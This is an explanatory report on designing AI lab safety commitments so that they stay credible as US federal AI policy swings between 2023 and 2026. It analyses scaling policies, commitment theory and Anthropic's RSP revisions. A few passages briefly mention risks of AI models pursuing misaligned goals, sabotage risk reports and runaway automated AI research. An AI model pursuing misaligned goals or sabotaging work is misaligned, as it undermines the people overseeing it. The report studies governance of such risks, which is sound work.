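# Designing AI lab safety commitments to survive abrupt shifts in government policy

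## What AI labs promise, and how US policy has swung since 2023

AI safety commitments are promises by AI labs, the companies building the most capable AI models, about how they will test those models, guard them against theft and, in some cases, hold them back from release. Seven US companies made joint pledges at the White House in July 2023. The first company policy tying safeguards to what a model can do followed that September, and no federal statute required either the pledges or the policy.

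In the three years since then, federal officials have told developers to report on their largest training runs, cancelled that requirement, set out to overturn state AI laws, fought one lab over the limits it placed on military use of its models, and asked the whole industry to show them new models before release. Each was a policy shift, meaning a quick change in what a government requires, tolerates or punishes. Whether a lab's promise survives such a shift depends largely on who has the power to alter it.

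### Five kinds of promise, and who can change each

A scaling policy (some companies say "frontier safety framework") is a published document in which an AI developer states which safeguards it will require for which model capabilities. The developer writes the policy and can change it without anyone else's approval. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set conditions under which the company would halt deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve include terms for updating the policy.

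A public pledge is looser because a company can drop it without anyone's consent. Companies often make these pledges alongside competitors and at a government's invitation. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked sixteen companies whether they would keep the pledges they had made to President Biden (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI, Scale AI and Nvidia answered, more or less directly, that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company would work with the new administration and pointed to two tweets by its chief executive, who had congratulated Donald Trump.

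Neither a lab nor its customer, investor or insurer can ordinarily change the terms of a contract alone. If one side breaks them, the other can sue. A government is an unusual customer, though, because it also writes the rules on what it buys and from whom.

A statute-backed policy is a scaling policy that the law requires a developer to publish and follow. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets and assesses capability thresholds. The company still chooses most of the content, but the state legislature can amend or repeal the requirement, and Congress could override the state law entirely, which is called preemption.

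Last, a company's charter, its founding legal document, can include a safety purpose or reserve board seats for people with no financial stake. Changing the charter usually requires a vote of directors and shareholders under one state's corporate law. A new president has no part in that process, but the owners do, and they may care less about the safety purpose than the founders did.

### How a scaling policy works

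Like most scaling policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework consists largely of if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place, or to delay, once a model reaches a stated capability. The part on biological and chemical weapons in the framework's second version, which METR excerpts, reads as follows.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model, from which the company derives a threshold. An AI model counts as "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats an old textbook would not qualify.

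The company then tests the model with methods meant to bring out its full abilities. If the model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have security controls in place during development. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI has already judged that its deep research tool, before mitigations, was close to giving novices the kind of help that defines High.

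Each company decides for itself whether test results cross the line and whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies also word their commitments with varying firmness. Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative to allow flexibility, and xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Each company can also revise its document, so a threshold that binds this year's model may no longer bind next year's. Anthropic has already replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which METR used in its comparison, with a version 3.

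### The swings in federal policy, 2023 to 2026

In the entries below, "toward control" means more government say over what developers do. This does not always mean more safety, as the Pentagon dispute of early 2026 shows.

- *July 21, 2023. Toward control, by promise.* President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced their pledges. The companies promised internal and external testing before release, protection for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and public reports on what their systems could and could not do. The full text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), has an expiry condition. The companies intended the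 pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

- *October 30, 2023. Toward control, by order.* Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which appears in the official record as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defense. It told the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, which is testing that hunts for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was a duty to report. Nothing in the section let the government stop a release.

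- *January 20, 2025. Away from control.* On the first day of his second term President Trump revoked Order 14110, one of 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled with a single signature. His later letter to Congress, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms the date and names Order 14148 as the instrument. Trump also told senior aides to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The reporting duty had stood for less than fifteen months.

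- *First half of 2025. Away from control, in tone and in name.* Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts how Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. Months later the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included guarding US technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

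- *May 13, 2025. Both ways on one day.* The Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule on January 15, five days before it left office. According to the law firm analysis in Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have brought the first export controls ever on AI model weights and a worldwide license requirement for certain advanced chips. Companies had to comply from May 15. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The same announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), carried new warnings about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models.

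- *December 11, 2025. Away from control, at the states' expense.* Congress had considered a ban on most state AI laws earlier in the year. Trump now signed Executive Order 14365, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States on that list would lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for draft legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects. The order itself repealed no state law; that would take a court or Congress.

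- *Early 2026. Toward control of one company, and against a safety limit.* The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over restrictions on military use of the company's models, and the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

- *May 2026. Toward control, by agreement.* The government and AI developers made new agreements on testing models.

- *May 21, 2026. Away from control, within hours.* Trump was due to sign an order on government review of frontier models and pulled out on the day, as the lobbying firm BGR notes in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). AI executives already had their invitations to the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

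- *June 2, 2026. Toward control, on a voluntary footing.* Twelve days later Trump signed a trimmed version as Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests of their hacking abilities.

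- *June 12 to June 30, 2026. Toward control, then back.* The government turned its export powers on a frontier model with a directive of June 12. The directive ended on June 30, after eighteen days.

- *September 29, 2026. Toward cooperation in place of regulation.* Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in favor of "super intelligence", which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) dates to that day. The White House also presented an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

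- *November 2026. Probably toward control, from January 2027.* The midterm elections went the Democrats' way, in what Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, calls a blue wave. Members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for heavy-handed AI regulation, in the words of Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

### Why this is more than deregulation

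Up to December 2025, the record looks like ordinary deregulation by a new administration, except on chips bound for China. But policy can also reverse without a change of government, as it did in France. Kraus points out that France had once proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then turned against such rules in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, when the French company Mistral had become a serious contender.

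The first half of 2026 is hard to fit into that story. The lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, called the June order a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, traces the shelved draft partly to Mythos, a model that Anthropic described as too dangerous for public release. Trump's order provides for voluntary early access to models, which Biden's did not, but it imposes no requirements, whereas Biden's made reporting mandatory.

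Critics disagree about how much the June order does. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to exert control (both quoted by Lennett). The text partly supports both views. Section 3 states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, which supports Sanders. But that assurance doesn't extend to the rest of the order, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already hold under other laws, which supports Thierer. A lab would therefore have been wrong to read the June 2 order as a promise that the government would not compel it to act, and the export directive followed ten days later.

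Between May 21 and June 30, the administration shelved an order, signed a weaker version of it, and issued a directive that then ended. Policy can change this quickly because almost every move in the chronology came from the executive branch. A president can undo an executive order by signing another, and the 2025 and 2026 orders all state that they create no right enforceable against the government in court. Congress did little. As late as September 28, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

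The midterms may change that, though perhaps less than talk of a wave election suggests. Trump will still have the veto, which Londono expects to push any bill toward light regulation. Londono works for the libertarian Cato Institute, which favors that outcome. Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval, so tougher oversight is the more likely change in 2027. Smith thinks a federal standard is possible too, but doesn't expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear.

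A federal standard could also weaken the labs' existing duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed such a law, federal regulation of AI would grow, but a lab's duty under state law to follow its own scaling policy might lapse.

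## What makes a commitment credible when policy changes

A lab's promise can be credible, enforceable or durable, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. A promise is *credible* if outsiders have reason to expect the lab to keep it even when doing so puts the lab at a disadvantage. It is *enforceable* if an outside party can compel the lab to keep it or can obtain a remedy after a breach. It is *durable* if its force doesn't depend on which government is in office. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "credible" more loosely, for any commitment that other parties believe, even if they believe it for bad reasons.

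Suppose a lab is bidding for a large federal contract and promises the current administration an early look at its next model. Nobody could sue if the lab backed out, but it almost certainly won't, because it wants the contract. This makes the promise credible, but a new administration with no interest in early looks would remove the lab's reason to keep it.

Now suppose the lab agrees, in a contract with a federal agency, to test each new model for a month before release or pay $100,000. The agency can collect the money, so the promise is enforceable. But a month's delay could cost the lab many millions, so everyone expects it to pay and release the model without waiting. The next administration could also waive the clause.

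A lab might instead write on its website that it will slow down if the risks grow too large. This promise survives a change of president, but it barely constrains the lab, because the lab decides what "too large" means and can edit the page.

People often fail to distinguish enforceable commitments from credible ones. President Trump called the September 2026 accord with the AI industry "morally binding", but the one-page text sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The accord is therefore not enforceable, though it may be credible for as long as its six signatories want the administration's goodwill.

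### Why good intentions are not enough

A lab can make a promise sincerely and later have good reason to drop it. Economists call this time inconsistency: the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will build no dams. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can see that dams will be worth their cost once the houses exist. So they build, and the government protects them. Although nobody lied or miscalculated, everyone ends up worse off than if the government had banned building there.

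Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the policymaker picks the best option in each period, taking past decisions as given and expecting later policymakers to choose the same way. In their two-period case, this procedure ignores the effect of second-period policy on first-period behavior, multiplied by the value of that behavior. By the second period, people have already acted, so the policymaker has no reason to count this effect. The problem can arise without greedy rulers or quarreling citizens. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households.

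A promise to pause development has the same structure. Much of its benefit to the lab comes early, when it reassures regulators and recruits and perhaps persuades rivals to promise the same. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the lab already has those benefits and has paid for the training, so it only stands to lose by waiting. Outsiders can foresee this when the lab publishes the promise, and they should discount the promise accordingly.

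Governments have the same problem with their promises. Kydland and Prescott's second example is patent protection. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to withdraw the protection that encouraged it. A lab that pays for a safeguard because officials promise a later reward is in the inventor's position. Kydland and Prescott also note that a change of administration alters expectations immediately, before any new policy exists. A promise that depends on the current administration's interest can therefore lose credibility as soon as a new administration is elected.

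### Binding oneself

People can make a commitment credible by changing their own future incentives. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

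Schelling then points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A lab's promise has the same weakness if whoever can release the lab from it is willing to do so. If a lab makes its promise only to a federal agency, and a new agency head wants the promise gone, nobody is left to hold the lab to it. Schelling's remedy was to bet with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. A lab could likewise owe its duty to customers, insurers and several states.

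The people a lab makes a promise to also need some way to enforce it. Schelling observes that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to or contract with a company that was immune. "The right to be sued is the power to accept a commitment," he writes. A lab gives up that power if it words its policy so that nobody could bring a claim.

A lab can also stake its reputation, but only if outsiders can see both what it promised and what it did. In 1950 the US agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not set base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. Schelling says the plan to adjust aid "suffered from implausibility". A lab makes the same mistake if it promises "more" safety spending without stating a baseline.

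Breaking a commitment damages a company's reputation only if someone notices, and companies don't always disclose changes to their written commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had weakened their published commitments without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell learning from backsliding. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes, reports that when Anthropic revised its RSP, the announcement said in general terms that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments but didn't mention the promise about deleting model weights that was dropped with them.

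### Constraints and collateral

Concern for reputation can fail to make someone keep a commitment, even when everyone would see them break it. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied the English Crown, which nobody could force to repay its loans. James I borrowed about £112,000 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed about £20,000 in December 1609. The Crown did not repay a loan of 1617 until 1628. These kings had a reason to protect their credit because they would need to borrow again. But a ruler who fears for his survival cares little about future loans, and North and Weingast say that they have "very seldom" seen good behavior alone sustain a ruler's commitments.

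After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament represented the wealthy, including people with money to lend. Over the next nine years, government borrowing rose more than tenfold. Part of the rise must reflect the new king's need for money to fight a major war with France. But earlier kings had also wanted money, and had resorted to forced loans because they couldn't raise it on terms they would accept. North and Weingast leave the religious and wider economic history aside, so their argument depends heavily on the fact that borrowing rose soon after the revolution.

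A lab that writes, interprets and revises its own scaling policy is in the same position as the Crown. If it believes it will fail unless it releases the next model, it will give less weight to its reputation, much as a king at war did, and only a constraint that someone else controls will still work.

A lab that relies on an executive order is in a similar position to people who lent money to medieval kings. North and Weingast recount that these kings often honored their debts until they found a richer source of funds, then seized the old lenders' wealth. Similarly, a government that can buy good models from several labs has less reason to keep its promises to any one of them.

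Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) examines promises between companies and the collateral behind them, which he called a hostage. In the fuller model in his *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), a supplier must pay for special tools before the buyer confirms an order. Suppose the tools cost 10, making the product costs another 30, and the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without collateral, the supplier has to charge 50 to break even, because the buyer will cancel half the time. If the buyer forfeits 10 on cancelling, the supplier can charge 40, and the buyer cancels only when the product is worth less than the 30 it costs to make. The buyer can therefore gain by offering collateral. Likewise, an insurer or a cautious customer might offer better terms to a lab that stands to lose something if it breaks its commitments.

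But whoever holds the collateral may be tempted to keep it. Williamson warns that the holder can contrive a breach or seize on a technicality, and he suggests that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage. The collateral should be valuable to the giver but of no use to the holder, although it then compensates nobody if the commitment is broken. The federal government would be a poor holder for a lab worried about policy shifts, because a hostile administration could declare a breach and take the collateral.

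Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives a condition for when collateral makes a commitment credible. One person must decide whether to trust another, who would gain by abusing that trust. The collateral works if the second person values it more than that gain. It needn't be a formal bond. In Raub's example, an employee who might take an employer's training and then leave reassures the employer by buying a house near the office. Raub assumes that anyone who cheats loses the collateral automatically, but in practice somebody has to be willing to take it.

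### When a lab keeps its promise

These ideas fit into one rough condition. A lab that cares only about its own interests keeps a promise if

**C ≤ R + qF + H**

C is the cost of keeping the promise, including lost sales and any punishment for keeping it. R is the reputation the lab would lose by breaking it, q is the chance that somebody enforces it, F is the penalty if they do, and H is the collateral the lab would forfeit. The collateral might be money in escrow, or a bond that pays investors more interest after a breach. All the terms except q are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. The numbers below are hypothetical.

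| Situation | C | R | q | F | H | R + qF + H | Promise holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 15 | 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| Enforcement becomes unlikely | 40 | 15 | 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 21 | No |
| The lab adds collateral | 40 | 15 | 0.1 | 60 | 25 | 46 | Yes |
| The government punishes compliance | 200 | 15 | 0.1 | 60 | 25 | 46 | No |

Labs probably rely on R more than on the other terms, but it may be smaller than it looks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, concludes that the cost to reputation is probably too small to make a promise credible on its own. One reason is that voters may not punish a leader who breaks a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if their own country gains. A lab's customers may likewise accept a dropped safeguard if they get a better product.

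When a lab drops a safety commitment, part of the damage falls on other labs. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some observers concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything after Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments. Williamson describes the same problem in franchising. Travelers judge the whole chain by one outlet, so each outlet can save money by cutting quality while the others share the loss. Chains respond by requiring each owner to put up something of value that the owner can lose for cutting quality.

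### Four kinds of policy shift

**The government stops asking for the safeguard.** This happened in January 2025, when Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement. Keeping the promise is still legal and costs about as much as before, but q falls, as in the second row of the table. The cost may then rise too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market pressure to follow. Collateral is a good remedy here if someone outside the federal government holds it. In the example, closing the gap takes 19, and the lab has put up 25.

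**The government punishes the lab for keeping the promise**, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. With C at 200, the lab would need collateral of 179 to make the promise hold, and it would then lose heavily whether it kept the promise or broke it. Schelling also warned that two parties reach a stalemate when they bind themselves to incompatible positions. Lowering C is more promising. A lab with many other customers loses less when the government stops buying, and a court can remove part of the loss by blocking the punishment.

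**The government may take the decision over**, as it did with the export directive of June 2026. The condition then no longer applies, because the lab isn't choosing. If the government orders a lab to withdraw a model, the lab can't show that it would have done so anyway, and obeying may break promises it made to others, such as guaranteed service to customers. Government control can also end suddenly, as the June directive did, so a promise should state what happens when control returns to the lab.

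**The government demands more, or something different.** The September accord is a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On December 3, officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The labs are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews have January dates (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

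New demands like these use money and staff that a lab's older promises also need. If they raised C from 40 to 50 in the third row, the promise would narrowly fail. But auditors might also catch breaches, and an increase in q from 0.1 to about 0.17 would offset the higher C. Whether q rises depends on what the auditors examine. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight, and a lab could use that freedom to keep auditors away from its earlier promises.

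### Where the condition misleads

Some people at these companies want the safeguards for their own sake, so the condition is too cynical in treating a lab as purely self-interested. Suppose a lab's leaders value a safeguard at 25. The net cost of keeping the promise then falls from 40 to 15, and the lab keeps it even in the second row. But outsiders can't see this motive, and it may disappear when the people who have it leave.

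Collateral can help reveal whether a lab intends to keep its commitment. Raub notes that putting up a hostage, such as collateral, can signal that a person has no intention of cheating, since an honest person expects to get it back. A lab's refusal is weaker evidence of its intentions, because the lab may distrust the holder or fear forfeiting the money through bad luck.

C is also uncertain when the lab makes the promise. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being 40 and a 20% chance of being 200. Its average is 72, well above the 46 that the lab would lose by a breach, yet the promise has an 80% chance of holding. Outsiders therefore need to know how likely C is to exceed 46, not just its average. When C jumps, q and R will probably fall, because a government that punishes a lab for a safeguard is unlikely to enforce that safeguard, and many customers will forgive a lab that gives in. So the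 table's last row is too optimistic.

The most serious objection, to my mind, would be that some promises ought to be broken, and the condition is silent about which.

Suppose a lab has promised to withhold any model that can find serious software flaws, and a rival then releases one. Attackers can now use the rival's model, and the lab's own model could help defenders repair their systems. Keeping the promise might do more harm than breaking it, but a penalty large enough to deter opportunistic breaches will also deter justified ones.

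*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view of precommitment as a calm decision that prevents impulsive ones later. That view fits a lab that fears how it will behave in a race. But the later decision may also be better informed, because by then the lab has test results and knows what its rivals have released.

A binding promise can still be flexible. Kydland and Prescott's rules can depend on events that everyone can observe. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what labs promise, recommends making commitments conditional on warning signs, or on assurance that all the other frontier labs will do the same. As Schelling warned about loopholes, the more room a promise leaves for judgment, the less anyone will believe it. A condition such as "if a rival releases a model that passes this named test" leaves little room for judgment, while "if circumstances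 change" leaves the lab free to do as it likes.

No list of conditions will cover everything. Williamson observes that complex contracts are always incomplete, and that even the adjustments people agree on in advance often turn out to be mistaken. The English settlement after 1688 allowed for unforeseen events by letting the king change the terms of a loan in a crisis, but only if Parliament agreed. A lab could similarly keep the power to change a promise but give a veto to someone who would suffer if the lab changed it merely for convenience.

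## Conditions and escape clauses in scaling policies

No outsider can veto changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under its amendment clause, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who hold no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

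A scaling policy can also contain an escape clause, which lets the lab suspend or change a promise under stated conditions. The lab has to point to an event, such as a rival's reckless release, to use the clause, but it can amend the policy itself whenever it wants to.

### From a promise to pause to a plan

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2026) explained when it released version 3.0 that the original rested on if-then commitments. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the company was supposed to stop. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train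 or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safety measures that kept the risks acceptable.

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was on course to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. Within about a year, the clause had expanded from extreme emergencies to situations that could arise in ordinary competition.

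Anthropic kept adjusting the conditions too. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was well short of a threshold, and it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest evaluations had missed the old deadline by three days. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time the company developed models at the current one. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3.

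The company gave a defensible reason for each change. It argued, for example, that the three-month cycle had pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. But outsiders will find it hard to rely on a condition that changes when it starts to constrain the company, even if every change is reasonable.

This problem was sharpest in February 2026. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its scaling policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and, as Williams and Freund note, dropped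 that requirement. The timing does not prove that Anthropic made these changes because the old threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and the company had published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks anyway.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective February 24, 2026, drops the company's general promise to pause and separates two sets of safeguards. Anthropic expects to put the first set in place whatever other companies do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. It recommends a second, more ambitious set to the whole industry, but writes, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

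Four smaller revisions followed by July. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, after readers had found the wording unclear. In the current text, Anthropic writes that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where no commitment requires it. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 gave the trust more say over outside reviews and revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, is still in force, according to Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated December 2.

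Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated AI research, for the second time since February. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely. Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year made training nine times more effective, a doubled year would make it 81 times more effective. If the overall pace of progress doesn't increase, the threshold isn't met, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

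### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic's first reason for the rewrite was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

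Events since then support this. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, disagreed about how far below two it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward saying the models had not crossed the threshold.

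However, this ambiguity is a poor reason to drop a promise to pause. When Anthropic was unsure in the past, it put the safeguards in place anyway, and a policy can require companies to do the same. The ambiguity does weaken the hope that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, which was one of the RSP's original aims.

The second reason was the political climate. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models needed protection against the most capable states. By February 2026, it wrote, policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". The original promise had in effect depended on government help, though Anthropic hadn't written that condition into it, and the company removed the promise when the help didn't come.

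Government policy has since moved partway back, with the June order, the September accord and the midterm results, but Anthropic has not restored the promise. If Anthropic had written the condition down in 2023, it could have suspended the promise in February and stated what would restore it. An amendment includes no such terms for restoring a promise, so it is a poor way to respond to a government that changes course every few months.

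Finally, Anthropic argued that no company could build the highest safeguards alone. It quoted a report on protecting model weights in which the research institute RAND judged its top standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The quotation is good evidence about SL5, but it doesn't show that SL4 is out of reach for a single company. In version 3.0, Anthropic also moved the level below SL5, roughly SL4, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic may still be right that meeting SL4 alone would put a developer at too great a competitive disadvantage, but that is a different claim from saying a single company couldn't do it.

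### What the labs promise about rivals

Anthropic moved what remained of its promise to delay into Appendix A, a page of commitments that depend on competitors. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. These commitments leave four possible situations.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
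| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| At least one is close and can't make the argument | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell | To use its "best judgment" |

Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

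The bottom two rows probably apply more often than the top two. Several companies are usually near the frontier, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which scenario it is in. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and could lower them if a rival fell short. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. As a result, when Anthropic is unsure what rivals are doing, no rule applies, whereas the old policy would have kept the stricter rule in place.

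Appendix A became a practical question on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic, according to Zinner, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the automated-research threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because a company can meet the threshold through expected progress as well as through one model's abilities. But Appendix A depends on the company having a highly capable model or being about to develop one, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date for them. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

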